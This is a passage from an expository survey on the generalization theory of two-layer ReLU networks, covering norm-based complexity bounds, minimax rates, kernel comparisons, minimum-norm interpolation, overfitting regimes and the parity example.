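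These lower bounds concern the worst function that stability allows, so gradient descent might still avoid it. To check, Liang and colleagues trained 2,048 neurons on 512 examples in ten dimensions, with a linear target and noise of variance 1. With $\eta=0.9$ and no penalty, each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the data but kept large weights, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. With $\eta=0.01$ and weight decay of 0.1, all the neurons stayed active and the error was about 0.055. (The paper calls both figures training errors in one place, but they make sense as signs of overfitting only if they compare the network with the noise-free target.)

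A further experiment with 32 to 512 examples estimated the exponent of $1/n$ in the rate at which the error fell. Without a penalty, the exponent dropped to about 0.1 in five dimensions; with weight decay, it stayed above 0.5. But both experiments changed the step size and the penalty together. They show that large steps do not replace weight decay on these data, but not how small steps without a penalty would have done.

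## What does a small norm guarantee about error on new data?

Training often leads to a fit with a small norm, but that matters for prediction only if small-norm functions tend to do well on new data. The basic theorem relies on the fact that small-norm networks are bad at fitting random noise, so one that fits the real labels has probably found a real pattern. Other theorems describe how fast the error falls as the amount of data grows, and compare that rate with that of kernel methods.

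### Matching random signs

Give each of the $n$ training inputs a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, which is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions $F$ measures how well its members can match such signs on average:

$$\mathfrak R(F)=\mathbb E\left[\max_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i f(x_i)\right].$$

A set with only one function has complexity 0, because the function is the same whatever the signs are. If the functions can produce every pattern of $1$ and $-1$ on the inputs, the complexity is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues tested much the same ability by training networks on random labels.

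Let $F$ be the set of two-layer ReLU networks without biases whose norm is at most $B$, and suppose that no input is longer than $R$. Each network has the form $\sum_jc_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x)$, with $\|u_j\|\le1$ and $\sum_j|c_j|\le B$. Therefore

$$\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_if(x_i)=\sum_jc_j\left[\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i(u_j\cdot x_i)_+\right]\le B\max_{\|u\|\le1}\left|\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i(u\cdot x_i)_+\right|.$$

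No network in the set matches the signs better than the best single neuron with all the outgoing weight $B$. In the picture of the pins, the quantity on the left is linear on the region inside the rubber band, so it is largest at a pin. Extra width lets a network reach more points inside the region but adds no pins. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves this step for any dictionary and for infinitely wide networks.

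It remains to bound what one neuron can do. Removing the ReLU can only make matching easier on average, and we can show this one example at a time. Fix every sign except $\varepsilon_1$, and let $A(u)$ be the sum of the other terms. The average over the two values of $\varepsilon_1$ is

$$\tfrac12\max_{u,v}\left[A(u)+A(v)+(u\cdot x_1)_+-(v\cdot x_1)_+\right].$$

The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so replacing the last two terms with $|u\cdot x_1-v\cdot x_1|$ cannot lower the maximum. Since $u$ and $v$ are interchangeable, we can then drop the absolute value, which leaves the same average with $u\cdot x_1$ in place of $(u\cdot x_1)_+$. Repeating this for every example leaves a linear problem:

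$$\mathbb E\max_{\|u\|\le1}\frac1n\,u\cdot\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\left\|\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i\right\|\le\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{R}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because the cross terms $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_k\,x_i\cdot x_k$ average to zero. The neuron's outgoing weight can have either sign, which at most doubles the result, so

$$\mathfrak R(F)\le\frac{2BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

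With $B=5$, $R=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.1 for any number of neurons. Allowing unpenalised biases of size up to $R$ doubles the bound. An unpenalised skip connection needs a separate limit, because steep enough linear functions can match the signs arbitrarily strongly.

The dependence on $B$, $R$ and $n$ cannot be improved in general. Two neurons with total outgoing weight 2 produce the linear function $u\cdot x$, so $F$ contains every linear function with slope up to $B/2$. When all the inputs have length $R$, these functions alone have a complexity of order $BR/\sqrt n$. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) uses linear functions in the same way to get lower bounds for deeper networks.

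### From random signs to test error

To connect this with new data, we can compare the training sample with a second sample of $n$ examples from the same source. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the second sample does not change the probabilities, but it reverses the sign of the pair's contribution to the difference between the two average losses. The expected largest gap between training loss and true loss is therefore at most twice the complexity of the losses. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, changing one training example moves this largest gap by at most $1/n$, so it is rarely much bigger than its average.

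For classification with labels $1$ and $-1$, use a loss that is 1 when $y\,f(x)\le0$, 0 when $y\,f(x)\ge1$, and a straight line in between. This loss changes no faster than $f$ does, so its complexity is at most that of $F$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, every network in $F$ then satisfies

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{share of training examples with }y f(x)<1\;+\;\frac{4BR}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

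If a network of norm 5 fits all 10,000 examples with $y\,f(x)\ge1$, its test error is at most $0+0.2+0.015$, or 21.5%, with 99% confidence. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 2.2%. Bach proves a bound of the same form for any loss with limited slope.

The theorem requires us to choose $B$ before seeing the data. To use the norm measured after training, we can apply the theorem to $B=1,2,4,\dots$ at once and divide $\delta$ among these values. This at most doubles $B$ and adds a small logarithmic term to the bound. The network doesn't need to have the smallest possible norm, since the bound applies to any network whose norm is known to be small.

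The same inequality gives a lower bound on the norm needed to fit random labels. If a network fits random signs with $y\,f(x)\ge1$ on every input, then the average of $y\,f(x)$ over the inputs is at least 1. For networks of norm 1, the largest possible average is at most $2R/\sqrt n$ in expectation over the signs, so the expected norm needed is at least $\sqrt n/(2R)$. For 10,000 inputs of length 1, that is 50. The bound on test error is then above 2, which is useless, as any valid bound must be when the labels are random.

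Fitting real labels can also require a norm too large for the guarantee to be useful. In this example, once the norm exceeds about 12, the bound on error is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing between two equally common classes. A later section covers the evidence on whether trained networks have norms small enough for this kind of guarantee.

### Bach's rates

The bound so far depends on how well a small-norm network fits the training data. Bach instead makes an assumption about the best predictor and derives how fast the error approaches that predictor's error. The method minimises the training loss over functions of norm at most $\delta$, with $\delta$ chosen to suit the assumption.

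| Best predictor | Bound on the excess error | Data needed to halve it when $d=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Affine function | $\sqrt{d}\;n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| Network with $k$ ReLU neurons | $k\sqrt d\;n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Sum of $k$ functions of one direction each | $k\sqrt d\;n^{-1/4}\log n$ | 16 times |
| Function of $s$ directions | $\sqrt d\;n^{-1/(s+3)}\log n$ | 32 times for $s=2$ |
| Any function of limited slope | $n^{-1/(d+3)}\log n$ | about 8 million times |

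The last column ignores the logarithms. The bounds also leave out constants, which can depend on $s$ and, in the last row, on $d$.

These rates come from balancing two errors. The estimation error, caused by having only $n$ examples, is of order $\delta/\sqrt n$ by the argument above. The approximation error arises because the best predictor may have a norm larger than $\delta$, or even an infinite one. For a function of $s$ directions with limited slope, Bach proves that some function of norm $\delta$ comes within order $\delta^{-2/(s+1)}$ of it, up to a logarithm. The two errors are equal when

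$$\delta=n^{\frac{s+1}{2(s+3)}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{\delta}{\sqrt n}=n^{-1/(s+3)}.$$

For $s=2$, the allowed norm grows as $n^{0.3}$ and the error falls as $n^{-0.2}$. A finite network has a fixed norm, so $\delta$ can also stay fixed. Only the estimation error then remains, which is why the error falls at the faster rate $n^{-1/2}$.

The exponent depends on $s$ instead of $d$ because neither error gets worse when we add irrelevant inputs, apart from their effect on $R$. The estimation error involves only the norm and the length of the inputs. The approximation error is no worse than in $s$ dimensions because, as shown earlier, irrelevant inputs do not increase the variation norm. If every input coordinate is at most $r$ in size, then $R$ is at most $r\sqrt d$, which gives the factor $\sqrt d$. Going from 20 inputs to 2,000 therefore multiplies the bound by 10 but does not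 change the exponent.

When only a few input coordinates matter, an $\ell_1$ norm on the incoming weights gives an even stronger guarantee. It replaces $\sqrt d$ with a power of $\log d$, so the number of input coordinates can be much larger than the number of examples.

### Why the kernel norm does not adapt

Limiting the kernel norm to $\delta$ gives an estimation error at least as low as limiting the variation norm to $\delta$, because the kernel norm is never smaller than the variation norm. But the approximation error is larger because, as explained earlier, a function with finite kernel norm cannot put all its weight on a few directions.

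Bach makes this precise for inputs mapped onto a sphere by counting derivatives. If a function depends on only one direction, two bounded derivatives are enough to keep its variation norm from growing with $d$. But with 20 input coordinates, some function of one direction has 11 bounded derivatives and an infinite kernel norm. The number of derivatives needed to guarantee a finite kernel norm grows like $d/2$, as it does for functions that depend on every coordinate.

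One can approximate the variation norm by drawing many random neurons, fixing their directions and putting an $\ell_1$ penalty on their outgoing weights. This penalty approaches the variation norm as the number of neurons grows, but in general it takes exponentially many neurons in $d$ for some to be close enough to the right directions.

For kernels, Bach's argument gives the slow rate $n^{-1/(d+3)}$ even when only a few directions are relevant. This rate is an upper bound on the error, so proving that kernels do worse requires a lower bound.

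### A problem that separates networks from kernels

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, constructed a classification problem that a penalised network learns from far fewer examples than a kernel method does. The first two coordinates of each input are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ with equal probability. The label is $1$ if the first coordinate is nonzero and $-1$ if the second is. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs, independent of the label.

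Four neurons suffice to classify every input correctly, because $|x_1|-|x_2|$ equals the label. This function has a total outgoing weight of 4, and the inputs have length $\sqrt{d-1}$, so the bound on test error is about

$$\frac{4\cdot4\cdot\sqrt{d-1}}{\sqrt n}=16\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}.$$

Wei and colleagues prove that if a network has at least four neurons and globally minimises the logistic loss with a small enough weight-decay penalty, its error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. A number of examples proportional to $d$ is therefore enough.

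Wei and colleagues compare this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained in the kernel regime. With high probability, if there are at most $d^2$ examples, every predictor that combines the kernel functions of the training inputs has an error above a fixed constant. One explanation for the $d^2$ is that the label equals $x_1^2-x_2^2$, and a kernel that treats all directions alike does not favour these two squares over the other products of coordinates, of which there are about $d^2/2$. Wei and colleagues show that with too few examples, the kernel method has to rely heavily on random features, which fit the training data but do not carry over to new inputs.

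The network has this advantage only if training finds the global minimum. For infinitely wide networks, Wei and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent reaches it in a polynomial number of steps, but they assume that a neuron's output varies smoothly with its weights, which rules out the ReLU.

The constants are also large. For $d=100$, the bound above drops below 10% only with more than 2.5 million examples. It has the right order of growth, but it is a poor guide to how much data the problem needs.

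### The best possible rates

For regression with noisy labels, we know the best possible rate almost exactly. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, assume that each label is $f(x_i)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the inputs lie in the unit ball. The target $f$ has norm at most $C$, not counting its affine part. Minimising the squared training error over functions with norm at most $C$ then gives a mean squared error of order

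$$\left[C^{2d}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{d+3}\right]^{1/(2d+3)},$$

up to logarithms, so the error falls as $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$. A network trained to the global minimum with the right amount of weight decay achieves this. For uniformly distributed inputs and large enough $n$, the error on new inputs falls at the same rate.

They also prove a minimax lower bound. For any method, some target of norm at most $C$ gives an error of at least order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$. The lower bound is much larger, of order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, for linear methods, whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. These include regression with a fixed kernel and a squared penalty.

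| Inputs $d$ | Exponent, any method | Exponent, linear methods | Data to halve the error, best method | Data to halve the error, linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 3.4 times | 20 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3.9 times | 22 billion times |

The first exponent comes from counting the functions we must distinguish using the data. To come within $\varepsilon$ of every function of norm at most $C$, we need a list whose length is roughly the exponential of $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$. With $n$ noisy labels, the probability of mistaking one function for another a distance $\varepsilon$ away is roughly $e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring constants. We can therefore identify the right entry when $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$ is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. Setting the two equal gives $\varepsilon^2=n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$.

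Even with one input, linear methods do slightly worse than the minimum-norm ReLU fit, because they apply the same amount of smoothing everywhere. Parhi and Nowak illustrate this with a piecewise-linear function that oscillates fast in one region and slowly in another. A cubic smoothing spline, which is a linear method, either flattens the fast part or fits the noise in the slow part. The minimum-norm ReLU fit can put many kinks in the fast part and few in the slow part.

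In tests on two-input functions, a neural network and a thin-plate spline, which is a linear method, both recovered a smooth sum of three Gaussian bumps well. But the spline did poorly on a triangular wave that varied in only one direction. These comparisons are visual and use hand-tuned penalties, so they show the effect but don't measure its size.

The exponent can stay above $\tfrac12$ in any number of dimensions because the theorem assumes that the target has a norm of at most $C$. Bach's rate for general functions, which doesn't rely on this assumption, gets very slow as the dimension grows. As described earlier, for the norm to stay bounded, the target must either be smoother with every added input or have irregularities of a suitable form, such as creases that run all the way across the region. The theorem gives no rate for the pyramid, for example, when there are two or more inputs.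 Even when the norm is finite, $C$ may be so large that it outweighs the improvement from more data.

### Constants that depend on the dimension

Parhi and Nowak leave the constants in their bounds unspecified, and these constants may depend on the number of inputs, $d$. If a constant grows exponentially with $d$, the bound may be too loose to be useful for large $d$, even with an exponent near $\tfrac12$.

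Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, obtained a bound whose constant grows at most polynomially in $d$. They limit the path norm, the sum over neurons of $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_1$ (scaled by the width in their notation), with biases treated as weights on a constant input. The logarithm of the covering number, which is the length of the list needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of every function in the set, is then at most of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+2)}$. The same balance as before gives an error of order

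$$n^{-\frac{d+2}{2d+2}}.$$

In ten dimensions, the exponent is 0.545 instead of 0.565, a small loss in return for control of the constant. The result also allows noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite results showing that a kernel method needs at least order $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples to approximate even one ReLU neuron to within $\varepsilon$.

In their work on $L^p$-type spaces, Li and colleagues recovered the best exponent for the same path-norm penalty. They prove that ReLU networks trained with it reach the rate $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}\log n$ when the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Earlier work had proved this for a path norm that uses the Euclidean length of $w_j$, which corresponds to weight decay. On a real problem, the unknown constants probably matter more than the difference of 0.02 between the two exponents.

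The same paper shows that if the target is only known to have bounded derivatives up to order $\alpha$, the error falls as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, up to a logarithm. With $\alpha=1$ and $d=10$ inputs, the exponent is only $\tfrac16$, and a matching lower bound shows that no other method does better. The rate is slow because the class of targets is so large, so a better penalty would not fix it.

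### Interpolating labels without noise

The regression results above allow for noise and do not require the fitted function to pass through every label. Exact fits to noisy labels behave differently, as the next section describes. When the labels are exact values of the target, a simple result holds for minimum-norm interpolation in any number of dimensions.

Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, consider inputs in the unit ball and use a weighted version of the variation norm. For a neuron $a\max(0,u\cdot x-t)$ with $\|u\|=1$, the weighted norm counts

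$$(1-t)^{(d+2)/4}\,|a|$$

instead of $|a|$. A neuron with $t$ close to 1 is active only on a small cap near the boundary of the ball, so it adds little to the norm. In ten dimensions, a neuron with $t=0.9$ adds a thousandth of what it would add with $t=0$. This weighting extends the ReLU spaces of *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) to powers of the ReLU. It resembles the weighting that Liang and colleagues derived for stable minima, which discounts such neurons much more heavily.

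Let $h$ be the fill distance, the greatest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest training input. If the target $f$ has a finite weighted norm and $h$ is small enough, every minimum-norm interpolant $g$ satisfies

$$\|f-g\|_{L_2}\le \text{constant}\cdot h^{3/4}\,\|f\|,$$

where the left side is the root of the integrated squared error over the ball, and the constant depends on $d$. The proof uses the small norm directly. Since $f$ itself fits the labels, $g$ has a norm no larger than that of $f$, so $f-g$ has at most twice the norm of $f$. It is also zero at every training input. The theorem then follows from a limit on how large such a function can be between the inputs.

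An interpolant whose norm is above the minimum still achieves the same rate, with a larger constant, if its norm is at most, say, ten times that of the target. This matters because gradient descent can end with a norm slightly above the minimum.

The exponent $\tfrac34$ is the best possible when every training input is at least a fixed multiple of $h$ from the boundary. A neuron that is active only in the gap between the training inputs and the boundary is zero at every training input, so the training data can't distinguish it from the zero function. Its $L_2$ norm can be of order $h^{3/4}$ when it is scaled to have a weighted norm of at most 1.

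In high dimensions this guarantee is weak. With evenly spread inputs, $n$ grows like $h^{-d}$, so halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 10,000 times as many examples. Exact labels give a slower rate here than noisy ones did because the two results concern different norms. Under the ordinary norm, the undetectable neuron could have an $L_2$ size of only order $h^{(d+5)/4}$, or $h^{3.75}$ in ten dimensions. The weighted norm allows much larger functions near the boundary, where most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies.

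### What fast convergence says about the target

A finite norm ensures that the interpolants converge. Li, Shi and Zhou also prove a partial converse: under certain conditions, if the interpolants converge fast enough, the target has a finite weighted norm.

They take a sequence of training sets whose fill distances $h_j$ shrink by roughly a constant factor each time, and let $g_j$ be the minimum-norm interpolants. The theorem has two conditions on the networks. First, $g_j$ and $g_{j+1}$ together use at most order $h_{j+1}^{-\nu}$ different neurons. Second, these neurons are not too close to being redundant. To measure this, divide each neuron by its weight in the norm and form the matrix of $L_2$ inner products between them. Its smallest eigenvalue must be at least of order $h_{j+1}^{2\eta}$. If the error then falls as $h_j^\beta$ with

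$$\beta>\frac\nu2+\eta,$$

the target has a finite weighted norm.

The proof uses dual certificates again. A certificate $q$ for $g_{j+1}$ limits the growth of the norm from one interpolant to the next:

$$\|g_{j+1}\|-\|g_j\|\le\|q\|_{L_2}\,\|g_{j+1}-g_j\|_{L_2}.$$

The two conditions keep the size of $q$ below order $h_{j+1}^{-(\nu/2+\eta)}$, and the interpolants differ by order $h_j^\beta$. The increases in norm therefore have a finite sum, so the norms stay bounded and the limit function has a finite norm.

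The second condition is there because two nearly identical neurons with large opposite weights can almost cancel, so together they have a tiny effect on the function but may have a large norm. Li, Shi and Zhou show that the condition holds if each neuron's crease passes through a ball that no other crease enters and the balls do not shrink too fast.

The converse requires much faster convergence than the theorem guarantees. A finite norm guarantees only a rate of $h^{3/4}$. For the converse to apply with evenly spread inputs, the bound of one neuron per example gives $\nu=d$, so in ten dimensions the error must fall faster than $h^5$. If the balls around the creases shrink in proportion to $h$, it must fall faster than $h^{11}$. Many targets of finite norm may therefore not meet the converse's condition, so slow convergence does not show that a target's norm is infinite.

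## What happens when a minimum-norm network fits noisy labels exactly?

Suppose each label is the value of a target function plus random noise. The guarantee for noiseless interpolation relied on the target fitting the labels exactly, which meant the minimum-norm fit could not have a larger norm than the target. With noise, the target no longer fits the labels exactly, and a function that does may need a far larger norm.

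For one-dimensional inputs, we can calculate how much noise increases the norm. If $n$ inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, neighbouring labels differ by order $\sigma$ over a distance of $1/n$. The chords between them therefore have slopes of order $\sigma n$, and the slope changes by a similar amount at almost every point. For Gaussian noise, the sizes of these changes add up to a norm of about $2\sigma n^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$, this is about 2,000 for 100 points and 200,000 for 1,000 points, whereas the parabola $x^2$ on the same interval has norm 2.

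The norm grows more slowly when the inputs are perpendicular. For random labels of $1$ and $-1$, the formula for such data gives a minimum norm of about $\sqrt{2n}$. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that gradient descent also reaches a norm of order $\sqrt n$ when the labels are bounded. Even this growth stops the width-free bound on test error from shrinking as $n$ grows.

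### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An uninformative bound does not prove that the predictions are bad. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the limit of their expected error on new data as $n$ grows with the data source fixed.

| Overfitting | Limit in regression | Limit in classification with $K$ classes | Example |
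|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | the best possible error | the best possible error | local averaging with infinite weight at each training point |
| Tempered | finite, but above the best | between the best and random guessing | copying the label of the nearest training point |
| Catastrophic | infinite | the error of random guessing, $1-1/K$ | regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty |

Copying the nearest label is tempered overfitting because the copied label is also noisy. The target function's squared error on new noisy labels is $\sigma^2$, while the copying rule's error approaches $2\sigma^2$.

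Mallinar and colleagues also trained a deep image network to fit CIFAR-10 labels exactly after flipping some at random. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above the best possible error as the training set grew, so they classed the network as tempered.

### Spikes between neighbouring points

Joshi and colleagues analysed how minimum-norm ReLU networks with a one-dimensional input behave when they fit noisy labels exactly. The training inputs are uniformly random on $[0,1]$, and each label is the value of a target function with bounded slope plus independent noise. The network has unlimited width and a skip connection, and the penalty includes the biases, so the minimum-norm fit is unique.

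Joining the data points with straight lines would give tempered overfitting. At a fraction $s$ of the way between two points, the error is $(1-s)$ times the first label's noise plus $s$ times the second's. The average squared error is $\tfrac23\sigma^2$, however the points are spaced.

The minimum-norm fit departs from these chords when exactly two neighbouring points bend the same way. Suppose six neighbouring points have labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and call the middle three gaps $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$. The chords form a flat-topped hill with a downward kink at each of the two points labelled 1. Merging these kinks lowers the penalty, as it did for noiseless data, and the merged function still passes through both points. It continues the rising chord and the falling chord until they meet, at a height of

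$$1+\frac{\ell_2}{\ell_1+\ell_3}.$$

With equal gaps, the peak is at 1.5. If the outer gaps are a hundredth of the middle one, it is at 51.

How much damage such spikes do depends on how we measure error. If we average the $p$-th power of the error, a spike adds an amount proportional to $\ell_2\left(\ell_2/(\ell_1+\ell_3)\right)^p$. Let $s$ be $\ell_1+\ell_3$ in units of the average gap. For random inputs, $s$ has density close to $s\,e^{-s}$, so the average of $s^{-p}$ is

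$$\int_0^\infty s^{1-p}e^{-s}\,ds.$$

This integral is finite for $p<2$ and infinite for $p\ge2$. It equals 1 for absolute error ($p=1$). Squared error has $p=2$, the smallest exponent for which the integral diverges.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the network's error follows this pattern. For $1\le p<2$, with probability approaching 1, the error is at most $C/(2-p)$ times the target's own error, and for Gaussian noise and a zero target it is at least $c/(2-p)$ times the target's own error, where $c<C$ are constants. Under squared error, the overfitting is catastrophic even for a zero target. The error probably grows slowly with $n$, though, because the integral diverges only logarithmically at $p=2$, which suggests a squared error of order $\log n$.

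Whether the fit counts as tempered or catastrophic also depends on how the inputs are spaced and whether the categories are defined by expected error. With evenly spaced inputs, no gap is much smaller than its neighbours, and the fit is tempered for every $p$. With random inputs, the expected error is infinite even for $p=1$ (absolute error), because the network extends its first and last chords to the ends of the interval and these chords are occasionally almost vertical. Mallinar and colleagues define their categories by expected error, so by their definition the fit to random inputs would count as catastrophic even for $p=1$.

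If the penalty leaves out the biases, connecting neighbouring data points with straight lines is also a minimum-norm fit. The same data then have both a tempered fit and a catastrophic fit with the same minimum norm. If the penalty includes the biases, the minimum-norm fit is the one with fewer kinks, which has taller spikes.

### Why small norms make wide errors

In a fixed input dimension $d$, overfitting is benign only if the function passes through each noisy label and returns to the target within a very short distance, which confines its errors to small regions. Smoothness norms can penalise such sharp changes too heavily for a minimum-norm fit to make them. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove this for norms that sum the $p$-th powers of a function's derivatives up to order $k$, when $k$ lies between $d/p$ and $1.5d/p$. With noisy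 labels, every exact fit whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum then has an excess error that does not shrink with more data.

This follows from a scaling argument. A bump of height 1 and radius $r$ adds about $r^{d-kp}$ to the $p$-th power of the norm. One way to fit the labels is to put a separate bump on each point, with radius comparable to the spacing between points, $n^{-1/d}$. The minimum-norm fit has a norm no larger than that of this fit, so a typical point cannot have a bump much narrower than the spacing. The errors therefore cover a fixed share of the space as $n$ grows. The one-input variation norm corresponds roughly to $k=2$ and $p=1$, which is outside the theorem's range of 1 to 1.5, but narrower bumps also have larger norms there.

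Two-layer ReLU networks can fit noise with narrow spikes if training favours them. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, initialise most neurons so that each is active only on a tiny cap of the input sphere, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Training then stays in the kernel regime, where the remaining neurons learn a smooth estimate of the target and the cap neurons fit the residuals. The excess error goes to zero in any fixed dimension of at least two. The architecture therefore permits benign overfitting, but this training method does not minimise the variation norm.

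### The trade-off in sparse regression

The variation norm is an $\ell_1$ norm on neurons, and linear regression illustrates how noise affects solutions that minimise such norms. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) studies labels that depend on only one of $d$ independent Gaussian features, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. There are more features than examples, so many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly. The error on new data, excluding the noise in the new label, is the squared length of the error in the coefficients.

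Without noise, the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm recovers the true coefficients exactly, given enough examples. With noise, it must fit $n$ random numbers using few features. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces: The Role of Gaussianity* (2026) shows that this fit has exactly $n$ non-zero coefficients. The proof uses the gauge of the convex hull of the feature columns and their negatives. Each face of this hull is a simplex with $n$ corners, so the fit to a label vector in general position uses all $n$ corners of the face that the vector points towards.

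The noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt n$. Fitting it with the best-aligned of the $d$ columns takes an $\ell_1$ norm of only about $\sigma\sqrt{n/\log(d/n)}$. If this norm is spread over about $n$ coefficients, their squared length, which estimates the resulting error, is of order $\sigma^2/\log(d/n)$.

The minimum-$\ell_2$ fit spreads the noise over all $d$ coefficients, so the noise adds only about $\sigma^2n/d$ to the squared length of the coefficient vector. But it spreads the signal the same way, keeping only about a fraction $n/d$ of the true coefficient. With 100 examples and 5,000 features, the noise contributes about $0.02\sigma^2$ to the error, but 98% of the signal is lost.

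An $\ell_p$ norm with $p$ between 1 and 2 can do better than either the $\ell_1$ or the $\ell_2$ norm. Its error has two main terms, $d^{2p-2}/n^p$ from the lost signal and $n/d$ from the noise. The table gives the rates when $d=n^2$, with fixed noise variance and constants omitted.

| Method | Fits the labels exactly | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest $\ell_1$ norm | yes | $1/\log n$ |
| Smallest $\ell_{1.1}$ norm | yes | $n^{-0.7}$ |
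| Smallest $\ell_2$ norm | yes | constant |
| LASSO (squared error plus an $\ell_1$ penalty) | no | $(\log n)/n$ |

Going from 100 to 10,000 examples halves the $\ell_1$ rate and divides the $\ell_{1.1}$ rate by about 25. But the constant in the noise term grows exponentially in $1/(p-1)$, so the advantage of $\ell_{1.1}$ may take many examples to appear.

In simulations with 100 examples and 5,000 features, Donhauser and colleagues found that $p=1$ was best without noise and an intermediate $p$ was best with noise. The best $p$ shifted in the same way when they flipped labels in a leukaemia data set with 7,070 features and 72 patients.

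Neurons are not independent Gaussian features, and this can make a minimum-$\ell_1$ fit worse. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove that minimum-$\ell_p$ fits with $p>1$ can overfit benignly without Gaussian features. For $p=1$ they give a counterexample in which the features are scaled random signs and, with constant probability, the excess error grows at least as fast as $\sigma^2\log n$. When they fitted 75 noisy points on a curve using 2,000 cosine waves as features, the minimum-$\ell_1$ fit was visibly worse than the minimum-$\ell_2$ fit. The cosine features overlap heavily, as neurons with neighbouring creases do.

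### Parity: a failure without noise

Labels can require a large norm even when they contain no noise. *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* (Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, 2023) studies the parity function, which labels each list of $d$ signs with their product. The paper uses the variation norm with a free skip connection.

A function of one direction can fit all $2^d$ possible inputs. Flipping one sign changes the sum of the inputs by 2 and reverses the label, so the label alternates as the sum goes from $-d$ to $d$. A sawtooth in the direction $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt d$ with slopes $\pm\sqrt d$ and $d-1$ kinks fits these labels with norm $2(d-1)\sqrt d$. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that no function of one direction can have a norm of lower order than $d^{3/2}$, even if it may miss each label by up to $\tfrac12$, because along any direction it must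 change sign $d$ times within a distance of at most $2\sqrt d$.

Combining many directions lowers the norm to order $d$. For even $d$, the construction goes as follows:

1. For each list of signs $w$, take a single tooth that gives the correct label wherever $w\cdot x=0$ and is zero at all other inputs. Its norm is $4\sqrt d$.
2. Each input $x$ satisfies $w\cdot x=0$ for the same fraction $q$ of the lists $w$, which is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$.
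3. Average the teeth over all $2^d$ lists and divide by $q$. The result has the correct label at every input, and its norm is at most $4\sqrt d/q$, or about $5d$.

For $d=100$, the sawtooth has a norm of 1,980 and the average has a norm of about 500. The average already has the smaller norm at $d=10$. Much of a full sawtooth's norm goes to fitting the rare inputs with extreme sums, whereas each tooth in the average covers only the middle of its direction, where most inputs lie. No exact fit has a norm below order $d$, because each individual neuron correlates only weakly with parity.

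This result limits what follows from Bach's adaptivity, the property that irrelevant inputs do not increase the norm of a function of few directions. Even with this property, the minimum-norm fit can depend on many directions when another fit depends on only a few. Ardeshir and colleagues find the same behaviour for other rapidly oscillating functions of one direction, such as cosine waves.

They also ask how well the minimum-norm fit predicts parity from $n$ random examples. If $n$ is much smaller than $d^2/\sqrt{\log d}$, then with probability at least one half, every minimum-norm fit does almost no better than always predicting zero. The proof compares two norms:

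- A network can fit the sample with norm at most $4n\sqrt{\ln d}/d$, using neurons that are each active on a small cap of the input space.
- Any function whose root-mean-square distance from parity is at most $1-\alpha$ has norm at least $\alpha d/8$.

When $n$ is small, fitting the examples piecemeal takes a smaller norm than learning the rule. For 10,000 inputs and 20,000 examples, the proof's formula gives a root-mean-square error of at least 0.96, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

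Other methods can need far fewer examples. If we know that the label is the product of some unknown subset of the signs, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which signs belong to the subset. A number of examples proportional to $d$ then determines the subset. The lower bound for minimum-norm fits also holds when the subset contains a fixed fraction of the signs.

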